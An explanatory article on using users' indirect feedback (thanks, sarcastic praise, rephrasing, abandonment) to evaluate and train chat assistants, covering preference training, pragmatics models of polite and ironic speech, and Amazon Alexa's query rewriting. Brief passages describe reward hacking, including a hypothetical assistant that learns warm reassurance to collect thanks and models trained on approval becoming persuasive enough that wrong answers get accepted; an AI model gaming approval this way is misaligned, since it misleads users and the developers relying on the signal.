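# Reading user satisfaction from indirect feedback in conversations, and training on it

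## How a remark in a chat log becomes a training signal

People who use AI chat assistants rarely press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath an answer. Instead, they say thank you, make a sarcastic remark, rephrase the question, or leave. Indirect feedback, which many researchers call implicit feedback, is anything a user says or does in a conversation that may show how good the last answer was, other than a rating the product asked for. Developers collect it to measure how well an assistant works, and some also train the assistant on it.

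A user may thank an assistant before finding out that its answer was wrong. In an invented example, a woman has a bread recipe that calls for a fan oven at 200°C, but her oven has no fan. She asks an assistant what temperature to set, and it answers 180°C. She types "great, thanks" and closes the window. An oven without a fan needs a higher setting, about 220°C, so an hour later the loaf comes out pale and damp.

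The answer did not meet her need, but she felt satisfied when she read it and said "great, thanks". Of these facts, the company's log contains only what she said. A developer who takes her words as proof of a good answer infers first that she was satisfied, and then that the answer was good. In the bread example, the first inference is correct but the second is wrong. If she had thanked the assistant out of habit while thinking the answer useless, the first inference would have been wrong.

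A correct answer can also frustrate a user who does not understand it, as Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Lines*. It can be hard to tell whether an answer served someone, since somebody has to decide what the person needed. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play users who ask an AI agent to carry out tasks on websites. One simulated user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. The agent stopped before sending, and the simulated user gave it five out of five, but the automatic check, which was written for the original task, recorded a failure.

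### Four cues and their readings

A cue is one observable piece of indirect feedback. The four most important cues are thanks, sarcastic praise, rephrasing and abandonment. Each can mean either that the answer was fine or that it was bad.

Users may say thanks because an answer helped, or just to end the conversation politely, a habit they carry over from talking to people. They may also be sincerely grateful for an answer because they have not yet noticed a mistake in it, as in the bread example.

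A program that looks for approving words will mistake a sarcastic complaint like "Brilliant, now it deletes my files even faster" for praise. But a user whose script finally runs on the fifth attempt might write "oh wow, a genius at last" and mean it, with a little teasing. Text has no tone of voice, so a reader has to rely on what came before the remark to tell the two apart.

Users may rephrase a request, asking for the same thing in other words, because the answer missed the point, or because they realized that their original question was vague or thought of something to add. Follow-up corrections are ambiguous in the same way. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The recipe was a reasonable answer to the original question.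 A developer who marked it as bad would be teaching the model to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

Abandonment, when a user leaves without replying to the last answer, gives the least information about satisfaction, because the user may have given up in annoyance or may have got what they came for. Search engine companies faced this problem long before chat assistants existed. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, used "good abandonment" for a search in which the results page itself met the need, so the user had no reason to click on anything or search again. They concluded that treating every abandoned search as a failure is a mistake. AI-written answers on the results page make this more important. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, had trained judges review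 whole search sessions at Microsoft, with video recordings, and the judges rated 53.2% of the abandoned queries as successful. The sample deliberately included extra difficult sessions, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

### Why developers want cues at all

Users give too few ratings for developers to rely on them instead of ambiguous remarks. Rating a response doesn't help users with their current task, and Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that asking for a rating can disrupt the conversation. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant, compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones.

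The figures from a coding assistant inside Google are similar. Nam and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up or down on about 0.6% of turns. About 83% of users' messages followed an earlier answer and so could contain a reaction to it, but most did not. Automated analysis found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of messages, more than 13 times the number of thumbs.

Cost is another reason to train on customers' reactions, which arrive as a by-product of the service. The usual alternative is to pay people to compare answers, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of doing this well at hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Customers' reactions also concern questions that people really had and answers from the company's own current models, which suit training better than answers from another company's models. *Designing the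 Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) adds that users may be more representative than trained annotators, although that argument is weaker for indirect feedback if only some kinds of people thank or complain.

### From the log to a changed model

A company starts with stored conversations and, if it is careful, removes names and other identifying details. A program then searches users' messages for cues about their satisfaction. It may use simple rules, such as checking for angry phrases or counting the words that two successive requests share, or it may be a language model instructed to look for praise, correction and repetition. Some developers use a satisfaction estimator, a program that reads a whole conversation and predicts whether the user was satisfied.

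Next, the program turns each cue into a polarity label, which marks the preceding answer as positive, negative or neutral. The bread exchange yields "180°C: positive". This step loses a good deal of information. Liu and colleagues quote a user who wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which praises the answer but also complains that it stopped too early. A single label per message can't record both. Thanks at the end of a long conversation may refer to all of it or only to the last reply. Text that expresses no feeling can also be mislabeled. Nam and colleagues found that their sentiment reader often misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so they had to separate the developers' own words from the pasted text.

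Developers can then train on the labels in two ways. They can use the labels directly to fine-tune the assistant (train the existing model further), so that it becomes more likely to give answers like the ones users praised and less likely to give answers like the ones they criticised. Or they can first use the labels to build a reward model, a separate model that takes a question and an answer and returns a score, and then train the assistant to give answers that score highly. The reward model is useful because it can score any number of new answers that no user has seen, but errors in the labels carry over to those scores.

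After training, the company releases the updated assistant, and its conversations with users produce new logs that can be used to train it again. These users are reacting to a model shaped by earlier reactions, so a habit that users thanked the assistant for before will appear more often in the new logs.

### Pairs, single labels and reward hacking

The standard recipe for a reward model uses preference pairs: two answers to the same question, with a record of which one a person preferred. If r is the score that the reward model gives, the usual assumption is

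P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean an even chance that a person prefers A, and a two-point lead for A means a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant toward answers that score well. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the text from degenerating. Developers can also skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the assistant directly on the pairs.

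Preferences are relative, and Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative. If the alternative to 180°C had been 150°C, a sensible rater would have chosen 180°C, and the loaf would still have failed.

Chat logs seldom contain pairs, however. An assistant normally gives one answer, and the user reacts to that one. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, most practical feedback is unpaired. A developer can train a reward model on single good or bad labels in much the same way as a spam filter, to predict which label an answer would get. For training the assistant directly on such labels, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a method whose full name, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, refers to two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. For each labelled answer, the method compares its probability under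 the model in training with its probability under the starting model:

implied reward = log(new probability / starting probability).

Training pushes this number up for answers marked good and down for answers marked bad, relative to a moving baseline. Good and bad labels have separate weights, which helps when one kind far outnumbers the other, as complaints outnumber praise in many logs. Each answer is labeled on its own, so an answer the user gave thanks for can be used without a rejected answer to pair it with. However, the data don't show what a better answer to the same question would have looked like.

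All these methods optimise a stand-in for what the developer cares about. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. It requires no intention to cheat. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training leads the assistant to produce more of it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual course, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls, and the problem grows as the assistant's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. Lambert connects this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that training on human approval can also make models more persuasive, so that evaluators accept wrong answers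 more often.

### How much a thank-you is worth

None of this makes cues worthless. A cue that is often wrong can still carry information, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. For thanks, it reads

P(served | thanks) = P(thanks | served) × P(served) / P(thanks).

As an invented example, suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 700 of them help the user. Users say thanks after 10% of the helpful answers and 4% of the others, which makes 70 thank-yous for helpful answers and 12 for unhelpful ones. A thank-you therefore raises the probability that an answer helped from 70% to about 85% (70 out of 82).

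The absence of thanks barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones, because most users stay silent either way. Of the 918 answers without thanks, 630 still met the user's need. A developer who labelled every unthanked answer negative would therefore be wrong in about 69% of cases, compared with about 15% for labelling every thanked answer positive.

The strength of the cue depends on the ratio between the two rates of thanking, here 10 to 4, or 2.5. A cue with a ratio of 1 is useless, however common it is. The starting probability also matters. If the same assistant faces harder questions and serves the user only 30% of the time, with the same rates of thanking, thanks raise the probability that it served the user to just 52%. The same words then justify much less confidence, although a labelling program would probably give them the same label.

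The log shows that users thanked the assistant after 8.2% of answers, but finding the separate rates of 10% for answers that served the user and 4% for those that didn't requires someone to check a sample of conversations. These rates also hold for only one version of the assistant. Suppose that training on thanks teaches it to end every reply with warm reassurance, and that users now thank it after 20% of its answers, whether good or bad. Thank-yous rise from 82 to 200 per thousand answers. If the assistant still serves 700 users in 1,000, the probability that an answer served the user is 70% after a thank-you, the same as before the user replied.

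## Polite thanks and sarcastic praise: experiments on what speakers mean

How much we can learn about an answer from a thank-you depends on why people say thanks. Linguists studied those reasons in human conversation long before people began thanking chatbots.

### Thanking someone to end a conversation

People in a conversation normally keep answering each other, so they need a way to stop. Schegloff and Sacks (1973), in *Opening up Closings*, used recordings of real conversations to work out how they do it. Someone who simply falls silent can seem angry or brusque, so speakers exchange a pair of conventional remarks, such as two goodbyes, in which one person proposes to end the conversation and the other agrees. "Thank you" and "you're welcome" can also serve this purpose, but people use them for other purposes too, so the words alone don't show whether a speaker is closing the conversation.

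A chatbot user can close the window without offending anyone, so a typed thank-you might mean more than a spoken one, or it might just be a habit. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026), a study of the energy used in thanking chatbots, points out that the model processes a closing "thank you!" like any other prompt. The assistant writes another reply, the user leaves, and a program that checks only whether the user answered the last message will record an abandoned conversation.

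Calls to a helpline are probably the nearest human equivalent to asking a chatbot for help. In *Patterns of thanking in the closing section of UK service calls*, Hansen (2016) analysed 94 calls to a British housing association, most of them about a problem with the caller's home or tenancy. In 89 of them, at least one person said thanks at the end. One caller still said "okay thank you" after the agent couldn't answer his question and referred him to another agency. Four of the five calls that ended without thanks were complaints. A missing thank-you was the informative cue in these calls, unlike in chat logs.

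Hansen nevertheless argues that these thanks keep some of their meaning. In the 28 calls where only the caller said thanks, the conversation had gone smoothly. When the caller and agent thanked each other, they had usually been through some difficulty first. When the thanks went back and forth over three or more turns, there had often been a conflict or a string of misunderstandings. Hansen suggests that callers who repeated their thanks were partly apologising. Hansen inferred this from a close reading of the calls and did not ask the callers, but it is a reason not to measure satisfaction by counting thank-yous, because a program that did so could rank a quarrel above a call that went well. Hansen also discusses a study of medical helpline calls in which Woods and colleagues do treat closing thanks as a sign of satisfaction.

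Friends and family seldom thank each other. Floyd, Rossi and colleagues filmed everyday life in eight language communities on five continents for *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude* (2018), and picked out moments when one person asked another for something, such as the salt. People expressed thanks after only 51 of 928 fulfilled requests (5.5%), even counting nods and remarks like "sweet" as thanks. English speakers did so 14.5% of the time, and Italian speakers at a similar rate. Speakers of Cha'palaa, a language of Ecuador with no conventional phrase for "thank you", never did so in 96 cases.

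These percentages don't apply directly to chatbots, since Floyd and colleagues left out shops and offices, where other studies suggest that people say thanks more often. The differences between languages are a more serious problem for developers. If people bring these habits to chatbots, a company that trains on thanks will collect more positive labels from English speakers than from Lao speakers, even when it serves both equally well. Differences in how often the two groups say thanks would then reflect their manners as well as the quality of the answers.

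### Whether people are polite to computers

People often soften what they say to spare someone's feelings. Most users believe a computer has no feelings, but they might be polite to it anyway. People are kinder about an interviewer when that interviewer asks for their opinion, and Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether the same is true of computers. Thirty participants did a task with a text-based computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on an identical one, or on paper. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer rated it higher and more uniformly. A second study of 30 people, with computers that spoke, had the same result.

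The groups were small, and the effect may not have lasted. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants at a Dutch university. A computer taught them facts about American culture, gave them a test and praised its own teaching. In the original experiment, published in 1994, ratings averaged 5.6 when participants gave them on the same computer and 4.5 when they used a different one. In Heyselaar's version, the average was 5.7 in both cases.

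Heyselaar concludes that people no longer treat desktop computers as social beings and suggests that the effect occurs only with new technology. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants, being used to connected devices, may have assumed that both computers would see their ratings and been polite to both. Both averages are close to the polite ratings in the original study, as expected if participants were polite to both, although comparing different students three decades apart is risky. The experiment used a machine that called itself "this computer" and made no small talk, so it provides little evidence about chatbots.

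Real chatbot conversations suggest that most people aren't polite to chatbots. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website from April and May 2026. A language model rated users as blunt in 81.5% of them, polite in 5.6% and rude in 0.9%. The researchers had tested the model's instructions for each category on only ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT, and revised them until the model's labels matched their own. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between blunt and polite is very large.

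If only a small minority of users are polite, whether someone says thanks may depend more on the person than on the answer. Thanks from someone who thanks the assistant after every reply say almost nothing about any one reply, while thanks from a normally blunt user are more informative. A developer could account for this by comparing each user's reactions with that user's own habits, if the company keeps enough history.

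Polite users also put thanks in messages that ask for changes. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), a study of the language of prompts, gives an example that opens with "Great work thank you, great length!" and then tells the chatbot not to move on to future topics. Between people, the compliment would soften the correction. The study argues that chatbots don't need this softening, but users include it anyway.

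In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 378 coding conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. They found that satisfaction declined as conversations grew longer and users spent more of their time correcting errors. Thanks at the end of a long session may therefore follow considerable frustration, which a label based only on that message would miss.

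Language models are also polite in different ways from people, which is a problem for developers who use them to simulate polite users. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that models rely heavily on phrases that avoid imposing on the listener, even in situations where people prefer to be friendly and build rapport. Simulated users may therefore be a poor guide to when real users would say thank you.

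### A model of polite speech

Rational speech act models use equations to describe how people interpret each other's words. In these models, a listener asks why the speaker chose these words over others. The equations start with an imaginary listener who takes every word literally. A speaker picks words by predicting their effect on that listener, and a more realistic listener then works backwards from the words to the opinions and motives that could have produced them.

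Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, applied this to a man named Bob, who has recited a poem and asks Ann how good it was. In Ann's private opinion the poem deserves s hearts, from zero to three. She can say that it was, or wasn't, terrible, bad, good or amazing, which gives her eight possible remarks. The literal listener, L0, considers only how well each remark w fits each number of hearts:

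P_L0(s | w) ∝ fit(w, s) × P(s).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(s) is what the listener believed beforehand. A simple speaker, S1, wants to inform this listener but also to please him. The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of her concern that goes to informing him:

U(w; s, φ) = φ × ln P_L0(s | w) + (1 − φ) × E_L0[V(s)] − C(w)

P_S1(w | s, φ) ∝ exp(α × U(w; s, φ)).

The first term is high when the remark would lead the listener to infer the true number of hearts. In the second term, V(s) is the value to Bob of a poem with s hearts, and E_L0[V(s)] is the value he would expect after hearing the remark. Flattery therefore scores well on the second term no matter how bad the poem is. C(w) is a small penalty for longer remarks, and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best option.

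Bob doesn't know what Ann thinks of the poem or how much she cares about his feelings. As the realistic listener, L1, he estimates both at once:

P_L1(s, φ | w) ∝ P_S1(w | s, φ) × P(s) × P(φ).

If Ann says "amazing", the poem may be wonderful or she may be sparing his feelings, and he can't easily tell which. If she says "terrible", he can be fairly sure the poem was bad, because she wouldn't say that to be kind. Praise from a polite speaker is therefore weaker evidence than criticism. Chatbot users' praise is weaker evidence for this reason only to the extent that they care about being kind or seeming kind.

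Ann can foresee Bob's reasoning, and she may want him to think of her as both honest and kind. Yoon and colleagues therefore gave her three goals, each with a weight ω:

U_total = ω_inf × ln P_L1(s | w) + ω_soc × E_L1[V(s)] + ω_pres × ln P_L1(φ | w) − C(w)

P_S2(w | s) ∝ exp(α × U_total).

The first two terms again stand for being informative and being kind. The third rewards remarks that lead Bob to believe Ann has a particular mixture of the two motives. When the poem is bad and Ann wants to seem both honest and kind, an indirect remark like "it wasn't terrible" scores well because it partly reveals her opinion, and its vagueness suggests that she is trying to be considerate.

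The researchers registered their predictions and analysis in advance, then tested the model in an online experiment with 202 people in the United States. Each participant read 12 scenarios, which combined the four possible opinions of the work with three goals for Ann: to be informative, kind, or both. They then chose what she would most likely say. A separate group of 51 people judged what the remarks literally meant. As predicted, participants often chose indirect remarks when the work was bad and Ann wanted to be both informative and kind.

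The full model's predictions matched the choices very closely (r² = 0.97), but a version without the goal of being kind did almost as well (0.96). This was partly because participants almost never chose some of the remarks, which made those remarks easy to predict. A version with only the goal of informing reached 0.83. Because a high r² alone was weak evidence for the full model, Yoon and colleagues also used a comparison that penalises models for flexibility. It favoured the full model over the next best by at least 50,000 to one. Only the full model reproduced the preference for remarks like "not terrible" about the worst work.

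In the fitted model, the weight on being kind was 0.02 when Ann's goal was to inform and 0.31 when it was to make Bob feel good. The weight on how she appeared was the largest in every condition, at 0.44 or more. The experiment supports the claim that polite praise mixes an opinion with concern for the listener and for one's own image. But participants chose from a short menu for an imaginary person, and the menu didn't include thanks, so the experiment doesn't show how large each part is when someone thanks a chatbot.

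Some developers nevertheless treat friendly closings as evidence of satisfaction. Microsoft's scoring rules for Bing Copilot conversations counted thanks as a sign of the highest satisfaction, and Meta ended up using users' heart reactions to goodbyes as rewards.

### A model of irony

Politeness explains why someone might praise a poor answer to be kind, but it doesn't explain sarcastic praise, which the speaker expects the listener to recognize as insincere. Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, suggested that the explanation also needs to include strength of feeling. Psychologists describe emotions by their valence, or how pleasant they are, and their arousal, or how intense they are. Anger is unpleasant and intense, while contentment is pleasant and calm.

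In Kao and Goodman's model, a speaker looks out of the window and comments on the weather. The weather has a state s, from terrible to amazing, and the speaker has a feeling A about it, made up of valence and arousal. She may want to convey the state of the weather, whether she is pleased, or how strongly she feels. The model calls this choice of topic q. A remark u is useful to her if it would lead a literal listener to the truth about that topic, even if it misleads him about everything else:

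U(u | s, A, q) = ln Σ L_literal(s′, A′ | u).

The sum covers every combination of weather and feeling (s′, A′) that matches the real one on topic q. She then chooses among the possible remarks, with λ setting how consistently she picks the most useful:

S(u | s, A, q) ∝ exp(λ × U(u | s, A, q)).

The listener doesn't know which topic she has in mind, so he averages over all three:

L(s, A | u) ∝ P(s) × P(A | s) × Σ_q P(q) × S(u | s, A, q).

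P(s) is what he already believes about the weather, for example from looking out of the same window. P(A | s) is how likely each feeling is in that weather, and P(q) is how likely each topic is.

On a glorious day, "the weather is terrible" is false as a description and gives the wrong idea of the speaker's mood. But it correctly conveys that she feels strongly, since terrible and glorious weather both provoke strong feelings. When Kao and Goodman modeled a listener using valence (whether a feeling is positive or negative) but not arousal (how intense it is), the model interpreted the remark literally even given good evidence that the day was glorious. Once they added arousal, it inferred that the weather was probably amazing and that the speaker was being ironic.

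To find realistic values for P(s) and P(A | s), they showed 49 Americans nine photographs of sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy weather. Participants said how a person looking at each scene would rate the weather and how likely she was to feel each of seven emotions. In a second experiment, 59 other people saw the same pictures, each with a remark that used one of five words, from "terrible" to "amazing". These participants judged whether the speaker was being ironic, what she really thought of the weather and how she felt about it. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated "the weather is terrible" 0.90 for irony with one sunny picture and 0.15 with one bad-weather picture.

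The researchers compared the model with simpler alternatives by correlating each one's predictions with participants' judgments. They also estimated the highest correlation any model could reach, since people don't agree perfectly with each other.

| Basis for the predictions | Weather | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal words only | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Prior knowledge of the weather only | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
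| Model with valence only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Full model | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

Predictions based only on the weather matched people's interpretations far better than predictions based only on the remark's literal meaning. The design exaggerates this difference because a computer paired words with pictures at random, which produced many more mismatches than normal conversation does. Kao and Goodman also tuned λ and the topic probabilities on the same judgments that the model had to predict. Even so, the full model's advantage on valence is considerable, and a developer needs valence to label a remark as praise or complaint.

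### "Wonderful job" after a failed answer

The same equations can model a remark in a chat log, here with invented numbers. Suppose an answer can be terrible, okay or wonderful, and a user can call it a "terrible job", an "okay job" or a "wonderful job". Terrible answers please 10% of users, okay answers 50% and wonderful answers 90%. Terrible and wonderful answers provoke strong feelings in 80% of users, and okay answers in 20%. The topic probabilities come from Kao and Goodman's fit to their weather data: 0.3 for the quality of the answer, 0.3 for whether the user is pleased and 0.4 for how strongly the user feels. Their fitted λ was 1, so a user picks each phrase in proportion to how well it would convey the truth about the chosen topic.

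A user who wants to describe the quality of the answer says "wonderful job" only after a wonderful answer. A user who wants to convey displeasure says it with probability 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.07, compared with 0.60 for a user who wants to convey pleasure. But a user who wants to show strong feeling says it with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.8), or 0.44, because "wonderful job" is just as emphatic as "terrible job". For a user with mild feelings, the probability is 0.17.

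Putting these together, the chance that a user says "wonderful job" after a terrible answer is

0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × (0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.60) + 0.4 × (0.8 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 0.17) ≈ 0.19.

Most of this comes from the last term, strength of feeling. The same calculation gives 0.19 after an okay answer and 0.62 after a wonderful one. The right conclusion then depends on what the reader already knew. One reader has watched the answer fail, while the other hasn't checked it and knows only that this assistant usually does well.

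| | Terrible | Okay | Wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user says "wonderful job" | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Reader who saw the failure, before the remark | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| The same reader, after the remark | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Reader who didn't check, before the remark | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| The same reader, after the remark | 9% | 8% | 83% |

The first reader recognises the sarcasm and concludes that the user is probably displeased (74%) and feels strongly (84%). The second reader takes the same words as sincere praise. If the model leaves out strength of feeling and splits its weight evenly between the other two topics, the first reader's confidence that the answer was terrible falls to 65%, because a user then has less reason to call a terrible answer "wonderful".

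In this example the remark makes success look slightly more likely to both readers, and the first recognizes the sarcasm only because the failure was already obvious. Someone reading logs therefore can't reliably detect such sarcasm without being able to tell whether the answer was right. This is especially risky when a developer uses the same language model to write the answers and label users' reactions, because the model may repeat its original mistake, judge the answer to be good and take the compliment as sincere.

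Some sarcastic users name the failure, like the one who complained about deleted files. A run of failed attempts is a weaker clue, because it can also come before sincere praise for a script that finally works on the user's own computer. A developer who can run the script can tell whether the praise was sincere, but by then also knows whether the answer worked and hardly needs the praise to label it.

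### How well programs detect sarcasm

Sarcasm in writing is hard even for people to recognize, and researchers can measure how hard when writers label their own comments. Reddit users often do this by ending a sarcastic comment with "/s". According to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Don't you get it?!* (2026), an account of research led by Andriy Miranskyy, a panel of five people judged whether comments from a collection of 1.3 million were sarcastic, and their judgments matched the writers' labels 83% of the time. The labels are imperfect too, because writers add them when they think readers might miss the sarcasm, and a sarcastic comment without a label counts as sincere.

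Miranskyy's team found that an untuned version of the model behind ChatGPT recognised about 70% of the sarcastic comments. After extra training on examples, a version of Meta's Llama model reached 83%, the same as the human panel. The training made the team's models worse at other requests, however. Miranskyy suggests running such a detector alongside a general chatbot to flag sarcastic customers. The university doesn't say which version of ChatGPT's model the team tested, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. Reddit comments also differ from remarks to a chatbot, whose meaning depends heavily on whether the chatbot's answer was right.

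If most compliments are sincere, even a detector that matched the human panel would wrongly flag many of them. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 compliments to a chatbot are sarcastic. A detector that is right 83% of the time on both kinds would catch about 42 of the sarcastic ones but also flag about 162 sincere ones, so only about one flagged compliment in five would be sarcastic. Shao and colleagues' figure of 0.9% for rude users doesn't help estimate the real share of sarcastic compliments, because sarcastic praise is polite on the surface.

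If the developer discards the flagged messages, 796 compliments remain, only about eight of them sarcastic, but some sincere praise is lost. Relabelling the flagged messages as complaints would be a mistake, because about 170 labels would then be wrong, compared with 50 if the developer had taken all 1,000 compliments at face value.

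## Amazon Alexa: learning from requests that users rephrase

Someone who rephrases a request is still trying to get something done, so politeness and irony affect rephrasing much less than they affect thanks or praise. The new wording can also show what the user originally wanted, which a complaint often doesn't. Amazon used rephrased requests to correct errors in its voice assistant, Alexa, without paying people to label them.

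### Rephrased queries in web search

Search engine researchers had already tested whether rephrasing is a sign of failure. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) used pairs of consecutive queries from a week of a commercial search engine's logs. For each pair, at least three judges reviewed the session, including the results pages and the user's clicks, and decided whether the first query had satisfied the user. The final data contained about 6,000 pairs.

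Search companies often treated a click on a result as a sign of success. In this data, that rule was right only 39% of the time. Requiring the user to also stay on the page for 50 seconds raised this to 61%. A model that used only the next query was right 79% of the time, and one that used clicks and the next query was right 84% of the time.

When the model based on the next query labelled a search a failure, the judges agreed in 98% of cases. But it found only 68% of the failures, partly because some dissatisfied users gave up or moved on to something else. A rephrased query was therefore much stronger evidence of failure than the lack of one was of success. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because the judges could see the second query when they assessed the first and may have taken rephrasing as a sign of failure.

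The model also had to recognize rephrasing, which shared words don't reliably indicate. "Weather in new york city" and "hotels in new york city" have four of their five words in common but ask for different things. Someone who looks up the heights of several celebrities will type many similar queries in quick succession and may be happy with every answer. A simple rule that looked for a similar query within five minutes identified rephrasing with 77% accuracy. A model with more information about the wording, timing and search results reached 87%.

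### How Alexa's system worked

Alexa converts speech to text, and a language-understanding program then works out what the user wants. Either step can go wrong. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a user who asks for the band Imagine Dragons, but the speech recognizer transcribes the name as "maj and dragons". Alexa can't find a band by that name. Some users give up, some ask for pop music instead, and others repeat the band's name more clearly. Amazon's system looked for rewordings that had worked for earlier users and substituted them when someone else ran into the same problem.

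The system used three months of anonymized logs from millions of customers. It divided the logs into sessions, in which no more than 45 seconds passed between consecutive requests. It converted each request into a structured interpretation, such as "play music, album name: Despicable Me", so that it could count requests with the same meaning together.

Each session then received a failure ending if the user interrupted with a command like "stop" or left after Alexa had failed to handle the request, and a success ending otherwise. A session in which the user silently put up with the wrong song therefore counted as a success.

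Ponnusamy and colleagues treated the sessions as paths through an absorbing Markov chain. A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each one to the next, whatever happened earlier. It is absorbing if every path eventually reaches a state that it can't leave. Here, the requests were the ordinary states, and success and failure were the absorbing ones. The probabilities came from counts:

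P(j | i) = number of times j directly followed i / number of times i occurred.

For a user who started with request s, the system gave every possible rewrite t a score:

score(t) = V(s, t) × P(success | t).

V(s, t) is the average number of times that a session starting with s reaches t. If Q is the table of probabilities of moving from one request to another, and I is the identity matrix, the values of V are the entries of

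I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)^(−1).

The powers of Q cover sessions in which the user reaches t after one step, two steps and so on. The score is therefore the probability that a session starting with s will end in success immediately after t. The system chose the request with the highest score, and if that was s itself, it left the user's request unchanged.

### Three requests and their scores

Suppose the logs contain the following counts, which are invented.

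| Request | Then "maj and dragons" | Then "imagine dragons" | Then "pop music" | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "play maj and dragons" | 20 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| "play imagine dragons" | 0 | 0 | 25 | 450 | 25 |
| "play pop music" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 160 | 40 |

After the faulty request, 20% of users get the same transcription again. A session that starts with it therefore contains it 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times on average. The session reaches "imagine dragons" 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 times, and "pop music" 1.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.15 times, since users can get there by either route. The scores are:

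- "play maj and dragons": 1.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.06
- "play imagine dragons": 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- "play pop music": 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12

The remaining 37% of sessions end in failure. The system rewrites "maj and dragons" as "imagine dragons" because far more users turn to that request than to "pop music", which works almost as often. When a session starts with "imagine dragons", that request scores 0.9 and "pop music" scores 0.04, so the system leaves the request unchanged.

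Amazon's real chain had about a million states and was too large to solve at once, so the system followed paths of up to five steps from each starting request. It stored the rewrites in a lookup table and updated them daily. It didn't ask users to confirm a rewrite, because Amazon considered the extra question an annoyance. The system changed the text passed between Alexa's speech and language models without changing either model.

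### Results in use

Ponnusamy and colleagues had 5,679 of the Markov chain's rewrites checked by hand. They found that 93.4% were accurate, and that 12 improved the user's experience for every one that made it worse. A neural network trained on pairs of failed and successful requests was accurate on 55.2% of the same requests. The comparison favoured the Markov chain because it had chosen which requests to rewrite, while the network had to rewrite all of them.

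Amazon then spent more than two weeks comparing users who received rewrites with users who didn't. Rewriting reduced the defect rate on the affected requests by more than 30%. Three months after the launch, rewrites that did significantly better than the original request outnumbered those that did significantly worse by 11.8 to 1. This ratio counts each rewrite once, however many people used it, and leaves out rewrites with no clear effect.

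Amazon detected problems in its logs with a model that took the user's words and Alexa's response as input. The live results therefore depend on how well that model detected failures, and it could miss one when a user accepted the wrong song without complaining. The manual check is important because it gave almost the same ratio without relying on users to object.

### Changed minds and accepted substitutes

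Some of the bad rewrites came from users who had given up on what they first wanted. The system changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne", which is a different album. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the first request may have often failed for a while, so users asked for something similar instead. The system also changed "play swaggy playlist" to "shuffle my songs". Users who couldn't get a particular playlist had tried many different requests, and a general request was what they had in common.

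The Markov chain treats these cases the same as a corrected transcription. If the first two requests in the invented table were for "carter five" and "carter four", with the same counts, the score for the substitute would still be 0.45. The calculation identifies the request users are likely to end up with, which may not be the one they wanted.

Rules can catch rewrites that are too general, but it is harder to write rules for rewrites that change a title or artist, because such changes often fix a real mistake. Amazon therefore compared how often users had trouble with and without each rewrite, and removed the rewrites that did significantly worse. This removes a rewrite that plays the wrong thing only if enough users object to it. If users ask for one album but let another play, the rewrite looks successful.

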